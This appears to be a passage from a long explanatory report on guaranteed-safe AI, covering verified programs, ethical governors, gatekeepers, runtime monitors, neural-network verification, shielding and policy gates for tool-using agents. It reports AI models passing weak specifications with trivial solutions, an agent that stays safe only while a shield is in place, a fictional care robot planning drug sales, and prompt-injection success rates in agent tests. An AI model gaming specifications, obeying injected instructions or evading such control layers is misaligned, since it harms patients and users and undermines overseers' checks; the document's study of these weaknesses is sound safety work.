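| Serbanuta and colleagues | Proof only, all theorems | Lean | 71% (Opus 5.5, first official check) | 100% (up to 40 checks) |

Much of the rise from 13.8% comes from letting the model try again. On the 50 problems with the longest proofs, Opus 5.5 succeeded on the first attempt only 36% of the time, but it proved almost all of them within ten attempts. Better models also account for some of the rise. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none at any setting, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at most settings. Opus may have seen the published Verus proofs during training and remembered a useful invariant, but it can't have copied Lean proofs of these theorems because none existed.

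Each of these problems is a short, self-contained program, while the parts of a kernel depend on one another. Bursuc and colleagues also found that proofs were less likely to succeed when the model's program was longer. So the results don't mean that an AI could now redo seL4 for a few thousand dollars.

#### What the word "verified" can hide

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show that a high acceptance rate can mean little. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier team's method for generating verified programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of short tasks, but 94.7% of those contained no statement of what should be true when the program finished. Dafny had confirmed that these programs would stop, among other things, but it had assumed the expected outputs instead of proving them.

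Their own method requires each program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes.

In *AxDafny* (2026), the gap is in running time. The paper reports verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems, but only six of the 52 passed the ordinary tests. Another 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. The proofs were required to cover only what the programs computed, not how long they took. A dosing program with the same defect would always calculate the right dose but often deliver it late. In both studies, testing exposed the problem.

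### Why this does not carry over to hospitals

The overseers want to prove that the chance of a violation on the ward tonight is at most one in a million. This claim has three parts: that the dosing program does what its designers intended, that the risks of 720 decisions add up to no more than the limit, and that the risk per decision is below 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. AI can now help a great deal with the first part, and the second is easy arithmetic. But the risk per decision depends on pumps, sockets and nurses, and a better prover doesn't help reduce or measure it.

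Mathematics avoids this difficulty because its axioms define its subject, so Seed-Prover's premises about triangles don't have to be checked by observation. Programs come close, since the rules of a programming language define what each instruction does. But even there, some of the premises rest on observation. Serbanuta and colleagues' theorems are about Lean translations of the Rust programs. To check that the translations behave like the originals, the team ran 19,555 test cases on 105 of the programs, and every result matched. These tests are good evidence, but Bringsjord and colleagues called this sort of evidence unreliable.

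A hospital ward also lacks fast feedback. An agent can repeatedly submit a proof to Lean, read the error message and try again within seconds. But if it misjudges how quickly nurses respond at four in the morning, it may need months of records to correct the error, and patients may suffer in the meantime.

The benchmarks also leave out much of what a hospital would need. Xie and colleagues excluded problems with non-integer arithmetic, because Verus did not support it, and discarded any problem that neither an AI agent nor an expert could verify within two 20-minute periods. In one case, Serbanuta and colleagues had to replace a square root with a whole-number version. A model of a hospital ward would contain many fractional doses, flow rates and probabilities, and its hard cases would not be filtered out in advance.

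Better provers could make a faulty world model more dangerous. As with the jammed pump, a single inconsistency among four million formulas would be enough to prove that R1 may end H1's life support. A slow prover in 2006 might never have found it. An AI system that searches for a proof of whatever its user wants could find the inconsistency and use it without intending to deceive, just as the models in Bursuc and colleagues' tests gave trivial solutions when a specification was weak. The checker would accept the proof because each step would be valid. Before relying on these provers, overseers should therefore have them try to prove something absurd from the world model, and repair the model if they succeed.

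## The trusted layer between a decision and its effect

A proof protects a patient only if the robot can't act without one. Several designs try to ensure this by having one component propose an action and a separate, simpler component control whether it takes effect. On the ward, R2's planning software might propose a dose, while a small circuit in the pump keeps the pump from running without a valid authorisation. The planner can then be large, learned or full of bugs, as long as the circuit works and nothing else can start the pump.

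The circuit has the easier task because it only has to recognise unacceptable actions, not find good ones. It belongs to the trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. The trusted base also includes whatever signals to the circuit that a nurse has given authorisation.

### Arkin's ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) puts such a component between an armed unmanned aircraft's controller and its weapons. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits.

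The governor works from two sets of constraints. The prohibitions, F, come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. The obligations, O, come from the rules of engagement. Each constraint is a logical formula that is true when its conditions apply. The governor lets a lethal action *a* go ahead only if

(no c in F is true of *a*) and (at least one c in O is true of *a*).

Otherwise it replaces the action with a harmless one and reports which constraint blocked the original, so that the planning software or a human commander can try something else. The aircraft carries on with its mission. If the rules don't mention a situation, the aircraft may not fire, much as R1 may not end life support under a code that doesn't mention doing so.

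An action that passes this test still has to be proportionate. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for a place to release it. It rejects any place where the release would break a prohibition, and prefers the one with the fewest expected casualties and the least damage. If the damage is still too great for the target's military importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack. In the prototype, importance runs from 1, which allows no collateral damage, to 5, which allows a high level. Arkin and colleagues made up these limits for the demonstration.

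They tested the governor in simulation, with a controller that tried to attack every enemy target it recognised, so that any restraint had to come from the governor. In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it may attack. One of the prohibitions is

TargetDiscriminated and TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark,

which is true when the aircraft has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. A cemetery counts as a landmark, so the governor blocks the attack.

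In the other scenario, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No rule prohibits attacking the convoy, and one obligates the aircraft to engage enemy convoys. The governor rejects release points from which a 500-pound bomb would damage either building. It then finds one that spares both, although the people in the taxi may die.

The governor minimises casualties only among the release points for one weapon, because the search stops at the first acceptable weapon. In the sample figures, the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers non-combatants within 2,000 feet, while a missile has a 20% chance and endangers them within 20 feet. The missile might have spared the taxi, but the governor would evaluate it only if the bomb had been unacceptable.

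Missing information also affects the two sets of constraints in opposite ways. Without evidence for an obligation, the governor blocks the attack. But if the hospital is missing from the map, the formula that protects hospitals is presumably false, so the governor may allow the attack. Requiring positive evidence that no hospital is nearby would be safer.

Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the US Department of Defense intended to use the architecture. He told Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening" version of the governor for health care.

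### Moving the check into the operating system

A governor that runs as one program among many protects nobody if other programs can bypass it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, illustrate this with a story set in 2084. A company uses robots to care for dying patients and installs a "deep-empathy" module called COLT to improve its results. One patient worries about leaving his young daughter destitute. The robot finds his recording of a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT decides this is right and instructs the robot to do the same. The operating system has only shallow checks, such as one against firing a gun at someone, so nothing stops the plan.

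Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore want every robot's operating system to contain an "ethical substrate" that separates all the higher-level software from the sensors and motors. Ideally, it would check every plan, action and software change. They took the idea partly from researchers' success in verifying operating-system kernels.

Each module comes with a list of what it considers obligatory, optional and forbidden, and a description of what it knows and can do. The module itself can work in any way, even "by throwing darts at a wall". A weak check would examine each module separately. The substrate instead combines the statements of all the modules with the robot's own knowledge and rules, and a theorem prover looks for a contradiction. A simplified version of the COLT story shows the difference:

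1. The robot takes care of the patient's needs. COLT makes this obligatory.
2. The patient needs money. This comes from an information-gathering module.
3. If the robot takes care of a patient who needs money, it gives him money. To do that, it must have money.
4. If the robot has money, it has either sold drugs or done some other, legal work.
5. No legal work is available. This also comes from the information-gathering module.
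6. So the robot sells drugs, which is illegal. From lines 1 to 5.
7. The robot must not do anything illegal. Its designers specified this.

Lines 6 and 7 conflict. Neither module produces a contradiction alone, but the prover found one in the combined set. The operating system could then reject COLT or look for the smallest change that makes the statements consistent.

Line 1 repeats the 2006 hospital example's assumption that the robot does take care of the patient. COLT implies only that it *ought* to.

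The default has also changed. The 2006 method required a proof before the robot could act, whereas this check requires a proof before the substrate intervenes. If the prover runs out of time without finding a contradiction, a system that treated this as approval would install COLT. The check also relies on the modules' descriptions of themselves, and a neural network's description might omit the one behaviour that matters.

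Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the system they built for the Navy-funded project did not meet this requirement, because some plans and software changes could bypass the ethical reasoner. They did not yet have engineering control of the operating system, and considered this arrangement satisfactory for the time being.

### Moving the check into hardware

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also give the example of a military robot stolen by terrorists. If the ethical controls are separate from the operating system, the thieves can delete them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that an ethical substrate would make this impossible, but thieves with physical access to the robot could install a different operating system.

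Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal addresses this by putting the check in the hardware. Their "provably compliant hardware" can act only when it satisfies a "provable contract", a set of formal rules enforced by secure hardware. The rules might require a cryptographic signature from an authorised person, or a proof that the code meets its specification. The stolen robot's motors would not respond to the new operating system because it could supply neither.

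This makes the check harder to remove, but someone could still open the robot and connect the motors to another controller. The guarantee then depends on how well the device's metal, glue and sensors protect it from physical tampering.

Better enforcement doesn't improve the rules. If R1's contract contained the harsh code J, tamper-proof hardware would make it harder for a nurse to stop the robot from killing H1.

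### ARIA's gatekeeper

In Dalrymple's founding thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, the trusted layer is partly AI. A gatekeeper is an AI system that has to understand the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep that agent within agreed limits. This is a much bigger task than checking a nurse's authorisation, and it seems to conflict with keeping the trusted layer simple. Dalrymple addresses this by trusting only a small part of the gatekeeper.

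He describes a workflow that uses advanced AI in three ways. Some models help people write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification. Others search for a proof that a controller satisfies the specification. A training process turns a powerful general model into a smaller network that is easier to verify. The proof goes to a formally verified checker. Teams of people must also audit the world model, because it is the "root of trust" for everything that follows.

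The programme originally had three technical areas, each meant to answer a common objection to guaranteed-safe AI.

| Area in 2024 | Aim | Changes by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Show that experts who aren't mathematicians can specify safety in the real world, using shared languages and tools | ARIA renamed it Tooling and expanded it |
| TA2, Machine learning | Train a controller that has a verified safety bound and outperforms uncertified ones in simulation | ARIA cancelled it |
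| TA3, Applications | Get an organisation to use a safeguarded system in production | ARIA renamed it TA2 and moved its main focus to cybersecurity |

Dalrymple hoped to finish with a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains, improving clinical trials or allocating 5G signals. He also meant the demonstration to influence governments and companies. If they believed that gatekeepers could make advanced AI safe within 15 years, and deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime, he thought they might agree to use powerful AI only with gatekeepers.

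#### From gatekeepers to secure software

Some of this work went ahead. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine British teams joined the applications area. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of the processes they described. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) reports that ARIA set aside £14.2m of the £59m budget for the software platform and its user interface.

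The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he had told colleagues that he would probably select no team for the main machine-learning contract. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and they stopped it.

ARIA later dropped the second phase of the applications area as well. It had wanted to show that offering AI through a gatekeeper was much less risky than offering it through a general-purpose chat interface. For this plan, ARIA had assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, but it concluded that this was false. A gatekeeper can restrain only the AI behind it, so an attacker with access to a similar model elsewhere will use that one.

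ARIA has therefore turned to protecting the systems that such attackers would target. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall is also a trusted layer, but it blocks a harmful message no matter which AI or person sent it. By November 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. Their aims ranged from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

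ARIA's call for proposals set out an eight-week cycle for these projects. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. Independent attackers, who can watch the whole process, then spend a week trying to break it. In the last week, the team studies the results and chooses its next target. ARIA pays for the attacks because a proof can rest on an incomplete specification, or on assumptions that fail once the component is in use. The programme uses the kind of trial that the 2006 paper described as an inferior alternative to proof.

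The original ambition remains. Ammann still lists medical devices, transport and energy as later applications, but the programme is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple is less hopeful about the timing than he was in 2024. In Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he says that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable probably won't arrive in time, and that the next best thing is to "control and mitigate the downsides".

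### Monitors, backups and time limits

Arkin's governor can always block an attack because an aircraft that doesn't fire can fly on. On the ward, blocking a dose leaves H2 in pain, so the trusted layer needs a fallback action. Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car has monitors and a backup system for this reason, and the ARIA thesis applies the same idea more generally.

A *runtime monitor* compares sensor readings with the proof's assumptions. If one assumption is that nurses answer within 15 minutes and a nurse takes 25, the monitor raises an alarm. The verifier itself can also run while the system is working. It then has to check only the current situation, which helps when checking every possible situation in advance would take too long. But it may fail to approve an action while the system is working, for example in the middle of the night.

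A *backup controller* takes over in such cases. Dalrymple wants it to be safe in a wider range of situations than the main controller, even if it does the job less well. For H2, it might deliver a low, steady dose and call a nurse.

The backup has to take over early enough for H2 to get the medication within the 15-minute limit. If the monitor takes 5 minutes to detect a jam and the backup needs 8 minutes to deliver the dose, H2 gets it with 2 minutes to spare. If detection takes 10 minutes, the dose is late, even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed. The guarantee therefore has to cover the main controller, the monitor and the backup together. Ammann's 2026 thesis describes certifying them as a single system.

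A monitor also can't detect a sensor error that affects both it and the controller. If both rely on a flow meter that still reports normal flow when the tube has come loose, the monitor won't detect the problem.

Dalrymple also limits the guarantees to a finite period, because errors in the world model accumulate as the system makes more decisions. Suppose a certificate for the ward expires every morning. If the limit is one violation in a million nights, the bound for 30 nights is 30 in a million, and issuing a new certificate every morning doesn't change that total. Expiry makes the ward safer only if someone improves the model before issuing the next certificate, for example by comparing its predictions with the night's records and discovering the locked fire door.

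### What each design has to trust

The four designs put the check in different places, but each depends on parts that the check can't examine.

| | Arkin's governor | Ethical substrate | Provably compliant hardware | ARIA's gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | A logic interpreter and an estimator of collateral damage | A theorem prover that finds any contradiction in time | The circuit that checks signatures and proofs | A small, formally verified proof checker |
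| Translation into formal terms | The laws of war as short logical formulas | The modules' descriptions of themselves | The rules in the contract | The world model and the specification |
| Sensors | Target recognition and maps | Everything that supplies the robot's beliefs | Any measurement that the rules mention | The data behind the model and the monitor |
| Actuators | The weapon hits where the estimator predicts | The motors accept commands only through the substrate | The device can't move without the circuit's approval | Pumps and motors behave as the model describes |
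| Hardware | The computer runs the governor correctly | Nobody replaces the operating system | The casing resists tampering | The chip computes the same function as the verified network |

The top row shows the main improvement. Arkin's governor has to estimate the effects of a bomb as part of its check, whereas a gatekeeper's checker only has to check a proof. Ammann observes that as proof becomes easier, the specifications and the assumptions around them become the main things that have to be trusted. Someone would still have to get the bomb's effects right, but in the world model instead of the check.

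A proof might show that a network never recommends more than 10 milligrams of morphine, but it applies to a mathematical function, while the chip in the pump runs a compiled program with rounded numbers. Dalrymple's thesis treated a high-assurance compiler for verified networks only as a "stretch goal". ARIA's cybersecurity call makes a similar point about ordinary software, since a compiler can introduce errors that were not in the original program. ARIA wants to extend proofs through the compiled program down to the hardware, so that each step removes something from the trusted base.

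People in other organisations also need to know that a certificate belongs to the system in front of them. A hospital might receive a valid proof about version 4 of a dosing program along with a pump that runs version 5. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems.

### When a classifier supplies the facts

The hardest entries in the table are the translation and the sensors, particularly for words such as "non-combatant". No sensor measures whether someone is a non-combatant, so a classifier, usually a learned model, has to infer it from images and other data.

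Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that their work relies on accurate recognition of targets, which they believe will eventually be possible. Their perception system gives each target a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty. Someone sets a threshold before the mission. Once the certainty passes the threshold, the governor can treat the classification as a fact. A proof that the aircraft may attack a vehicle could then run as follows:

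1. The people in the vehicle are combatants. From the classifier.
2. The vehicle is in an authorised zone, away from protected buildings. From the map.
3. No prohibition applies. From lines 1 and 2.
4. The aircraft must engage enemy convoys, and the vehicle is part of one. From the rules of engagement and the classifier.
5. The attack is permitted. From lines 3 and 4.

If the vehicle belongs to a family fleeing the fighting, the proof is still valid, but it permits an action that the laws of war forbid. Putting the check in the operating system or in tamper-proof hardware would not change this.

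The threshold gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the classifier is right 99% of the time for both military and civilian vehicles, and only one vehicle in 100 is military. Out of 10,000 vehicles, it correctly labels 99 of the 100 military ones, but it also labels 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones as military, so half of the vehicles it labels military are civilian. If the system treats the classifier's 99% accuracy as the certainty for each vehicle, all 198 will pass a 95% threshold.

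Combining several such facts makes the problem worse. If a proof uses five premises that are each 95% likely and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. This lower probability doesn't appear in the proof, because the threshold has turned the probabilities into plain statements.

#### Keeping the doubt in the calculation

GS AI can treat the classifier as a fallible instrument and include its error rate in the world model. Suppose R2 uses a camera to confirm who is in the bed before each of six doses a night, and the overseers will accept one dangerous dose per million nights caused by misidentifying the patient. If every misidentification led to a dangerous dose, the camera could be wrong at most about once in six million checks. Supporting that figure would take about 18 million tests without an error.

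The requirement is much easier to meet if the specification covers the whole system, as Seshia recommends. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related distinction between specifying how a system's outputs relate to its inputs and specifying what then happens in the world. The outcome that matters here is whether a patient gets a dangerous dose, and other safeguards may prevent that after the camera makes a mistake. Suppose a wristband scan misses one misidentification in 1,000, and only one in 100 of the doses that get through would be dangerous for the recipient. The camera can then be wrong about once in 60 times, which 180 tests without an error would support. The wristband scanner needs about 3,000 such tests of its own.

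The saving depends on the other safeguards working when the camera fails. If two patients have swapped beds and a nurse has printed new wristbands from the bed numbers, the camera may be the only safeguard that could catch the mistake. The error rates can also change when the hospital replaces its lamps or admits patients with bandaged faces, so the designers would have to enter a range for each rate.

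#### When the classifier defines the rule

R2's camera can be wrong about who is in the bed because that fact doesn't depend on the camera. A learned predicate in a specification, however, helps define what counts as a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues allow neural networks to link human concepts to physical states, so a network might decide which states of a patient's body count as "injured". The verifier could then prove that R2 is very unlikely to cause a state that the network labels as an injury. If the network doesn't recognise internal bleeding as an injury, R2 could cause a patient to bleed to death without violating the specification.

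An error rate in the world model doesn't correct this, because the formal system has no other definition of "injured" to compare with the network's. People can compare the network's judgements with doctors' on a sample of cases. But the network's label is a proxy, and optimisation may lead a controller to unusual cases that a sample of ordinary patients would rarely include.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that designers could use several specifications, or a distribution over them, when no single one is adequate. For example, they might train five networks to recognise injuries and require R2 to satisfy all five. This would help if one of the networks had learned to recognise internal bleeding, but not if all five had learned from the same hospital records and the hospital had never recorded a case of it.

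"Non-combatant" is harder to define than "injured" because it depends on the law and what people are doing, as well as their physical state. Arkin's algorithm accounts for part of this by changing a target's status to non-combatant if the target surrenders or is wounded. But a soldier can surrender in a second, and the classifier may not recognise the gesture.

A specification for the whole system could limit the probability that a non-combatant dies and treat each person's true status as uncertain in the world model. This makes the uncertainty more explicit than a threshold does, but the bound then depends on estimates of how often civilians look like soldiers and vice versa. If enemy soldiers start travelling in taxis, those estimates will be wrong, but the certificate will still pass every check.

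## When the constrained system is a learned model

In Arkin's aircraft, a learned classifier supplied the facts, but people wrote the rules. In many newer systems, the choice of action is also learned, and there may be no written rules to check.

Dennis and colleagues could prove properties of their aircraft agent's choices by checking its program, because the program contained the reasons for those choices. A learned policy, such as the neural network that imitates nurses, has only weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Someone could write the four-hour rule for doses in deontic logic and prove theorems from it, but those theorems would not show what the network will do.

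Researchers can still try to prove properties of the network's weights. They can also apply explicit rules to the network's actions before they take effect, or ignore the network's internals and check only what it produces.

### Proving things about the weights

A neural network is a long calculation, so people can prove things about it as they can about any other. Its nodes make such proofs difficult. A common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0.

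Consider a network with one input, x, and two such nodes. One computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. A designer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If x is positive, only the first node is on, and the output is x. If x is negative, only the second is on, and the output is −x. If x is 0, so is the output. The property holds in every case, and each case needs only simple algebra, but every extra node can double the number of cases.

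Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. They then checked 45 networks, each with 300 of these nodes and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). Earlier tools could handle only 10 to 20 nodes in a single layer.

The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, and outputs one of five advisories: clear, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

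The Reluplex program puts off deciding whether a node is on or off. It lets the node's values break the ReLU rule for a while, tries to repair them, and splits the problem into cases only if the repairs keep failing. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to determine the rest.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Two required that a network never call the path clear in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead, and both held for all 42 networks tested. Another property was tested on 45 networks. The program proved it for 41 of them in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. The program also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the original table, and the team planned to retrain that network.

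A further property failed for 35 networks, but the fault was in the specification, because the team later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The property required that "clear" never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and slow. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they can rate "clear" badly if they have just recommended a turn.

#### What verifiers can handle now

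The ACAS Xu networks have since become an easy test. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, needed less than three seconds for most of them.

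It works mainly with ranges. In the small network above, if x is between −1 and 1, each node gives a number between 0 and 1, so the sum is between 0 and 2. That range is too wide to prove that the output never exceeds 1. But if the tool splits the range of x at 0, one node stays at 0 in each half and the other gives at most 1, which completes the proof. α,β-CROWN passes linear formulas through the layers instead of plain ranges, which gives tighter bounds, and runs much of the computation on graphics processors.

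It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or about 94%. A few of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system stays within safe states | 12 of 12 |
| Message filters | 4,000 | Rewording a message doesn't change its class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the position of the intruder | 186 of 186 |
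| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to an image don't change its label | 18 of 18 |

The success with VGGNet-16 is less impressive than the network's size suggests. Each question concerned a single photograph and small changes to its pixels, sometimes to only one. A proof like this for R2's camera might show that slightly different lighting in one photograph can't make the camera mistake H2 for the patient in the next bed. It wouldn't cover a photograph in which H2 has rolled over.

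The ACAS Xu properties cover more because each input has a meaning, so "the intruder is close and straight ahead" corresponds to a range of distances and angles. VGGNet-16 takes 150,528 pixel values, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a pedestrian.

The control benchmark comes closest to the 2024 definition of GS AI because it combines a learned safety certificate with a controller and a model of the controlled system. The tools had to determine whether the certificate holds for every state within fixed limits. The winning tool proved that it does in six cases and found a counterexample in the other six. But the controlled systems have only two to six state variables.

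Language models are much harder to verify. They are transformers, and the winner settled only 61.5% of the questions about the two small vision transformers, even though the benchmark's designers had simplified those networks. *NOMOS*, a 2026 paper on tool-using agents, tested an agent with 26 billion parameters, about 340,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer.

The message filters, one of which deals with medical queries, are the closest systems in the table to a chatbot. A language model turns each message into a list of numbers, and the tool proves that the filter gives the same answer everywhere in a box that contains the lists for several rewordings of a message. Another rewording might fall outside the box, depending on the language model, which nobody has verified.

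#### Whether to believe the verifier

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to confirm. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that the property held in all 200 cases, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may be right. But the benchmark's designers had already removed images for which they could find a counterexample, so a faulty tool that always answered "holds" could also have gone undetected. In other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect.

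The tool that came second, Vibecheck, makes the question more pressing. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 questions and the organisers found no incorrect answers, which is good evidence, but it comes from testing. The 2024 definition calls for a certificate that other people can audit. The competition doesn't yet require one, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

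#### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Understanding how a network works can also make it easier to verify. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm that a network's weights implement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses such explanations to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy.

The test case was a small transformer that picks the largest of several numbers. The obvious proof is to run the network on every possible input, which would take about 17 million runs for four numbers from 1 to 64. If a researcher discovers that the network gives the largest number the most attention and then copies it, a program can check those two steps separately with far fewer calculations.

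*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how this also tests the explanation. An explanation that is faithful to the network makes the proof shorter and the bound closer to the true accuracy, so a mistaken explanation gives a poor bound even if it sounds convincing.

The method has only worked on very simple networks so far. Every explanation leaves out some small irregularities in the weights, and the proof has to assume that they all reduce accuracy as much as possible. These worst cases add up until the bound is useless. The 2024 paper suggests replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, but that would remove much of the reason for wanting a proof. An accuracy bound is also a weak form of safety, because a dosing network that is provably right 99% of the time could still be wrong for every patient with kidney disease.

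### Explicit rules over a learning agent

If a network's weights are too hard to analyse, designers can restrict what the network can do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a "shield" for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace its choice afterwards if that choice is unsafe.

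One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. When the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in every second, and to limit wear, it must stay in each position for at least three seconds. If the agent opens it at 94 litres, nothing has gone wrong yet, but another 6 litres may arrive before the agent can close it again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

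A program finds such limits by treating the problem as a game. The environment chooses any flow that the model allows, and the shield chooses the valve's position. The shield loses if the tank ever breaks the specification. The program works out which states the shield can always avoid losing from and allows only the actions that are sure to lead to them. The game for the tank has 602 states, and replacing the agent with a much larger network wouldn't add any, because the agent's weights are not part of the game.

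Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

The proof depends on the model of the tank. If the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts this as a win for the shield. So if a pipe bursts and the tank loses 3 litres a second, the theorem is still true, but the tank may run dry.

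Shielding can also affect what the agent learns. In one version, when the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the agent receives the safe action's reward for its unsafe choice, so it never has to learn to avoid that choice. Alshiekh and colleagues say this is not a problem as long as the shield stays in place after training. But an agent trained this way could behave safely for years and become dangerous as soon as someone removed the shield.

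#### A deontic supervisor for Pac-Man

The "normative supervisor" that Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2021 is the closest link between provable robot ethics and GS AI. Like the 2006 method, it uses a deontic logic and a theorem prover to decide which actions are acceptable, but it supervises a learned policy for playing Pac-Man.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes how the supervisor expresses the norms and the current state of the game in defeasible deontic logic, where rules can have exceptions, as in "birds usually fly". The prover then checks whether the agent's options comply. In ordinary Pac-Man, the player earns points by eating ghosts at certain times. A "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat any ghosts, and a "vegetarian" one must not eat the blue ghost.

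Even this rule is hard to enforce, because a ghost can also run into Pac-Man. The 2023 paper therefore also forbids Pac-Man from stopping where a ghost could reach him. It uses its own encoding in place of the original logic and prover. Its tests covered 1,000 games, and it acknowledges that Pac-Man may still eat a ghost. A shield could plan further ahead if it were given a model of how the ghosts move.

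Pac-Man must also act when every option breaks a rule. The 2023 paper uses weak constraints, which a solver may break for a penalty, so it can choose the least bad option. Standard deontic logic could not handle this kind of problem well, as the case of the surgeon Jones showed.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor to guide the agent's training as well as to check its moves. In its simplified Pac-Man game, eating a frightened ghost earns 200 extra points, so the reward conflicts with the norm that Pac-Man should be benevolent. That norm was too general to use alone, so the designers had to add that eating a person is not benevolent, and then define what counts as eating one. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) continues work on such agents and sets out a complete normative pipeline.

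The supervisor can get the exact position of every ghost from the game's software, but on a hospital robot it would have to rely on sensors and classifiers, which make errors.

### Company policies for language-model agents

Since 2025, the same design has spread to language-model agents that do office work. An airline's agent might read a customer's messages and then make tool calls, which are requests to other software, for example to cancel a booking. The agent's instructions usually include the airline's policy on refunds and changes.

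*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains why this is not enough. In realistic tests, the booking software carries out any correctly formatted request, even if the policy forbids it. If a customer's false story leads the agent to cancel a non-refundable booking, the cancellation goes through and nothing in the system signals that a rule was broken.

*NOMOS* (2026) tested an agent without extra protection and found that 36.8% of the calls it made to change something broke the policy. That figure uses the more lenient of two readings of the policy's confirmation rule, so the measured error rate depends partly on how someone translates the policy.

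*NOMOS* also measured how often an attacker succeeds by hiding instructions in the material that the agent reads. In a set of banking tasks, between 35% and 47% of these attacks succeeded. Across four sets of tasks, the standard attack succeeded between 7% and 70% of the time.

#### Gates for single calls

*NOMOS* compiles the written policy into a gate, a program that checks each tool call before it runs. Other teams have translated agents' instructions into access rules that a theorem prover checks, or into constraints that a solver tests at every call. These systems are very close to what Bringsjord and colleagues wanted in 2006, except that a language model does the translation instead of logicians, and the example decision is about a refund instead of life support.

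*interwhen* (2026) shows that people can now prove part of this process. A language model reads a policy rule and writes a formal specification of it in Lean, a program to enforce it, and a proof that the program matches the specification. One such program runs before an order is cancelled and checks where the payment came from and where the refund would go. The proof covers only the match between the program and the specification, so it would not reveal a misreading of the English rule.

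*MANTRA* (2026) offers a partial remedy with a method for building tests of these agents. It uses two formal accounts of the same task, one describing how the tools work and the other listing checks on the agent's behaviour. A solver searches for a sequence of tool calls on which the accounts disagree. For example, one account might allow an agent to assign a warehouse worker to an order before checking the stock, while the other forbids it. The search covers only sequences up to a fixed length, and it can't find a mistake that both accounts share.

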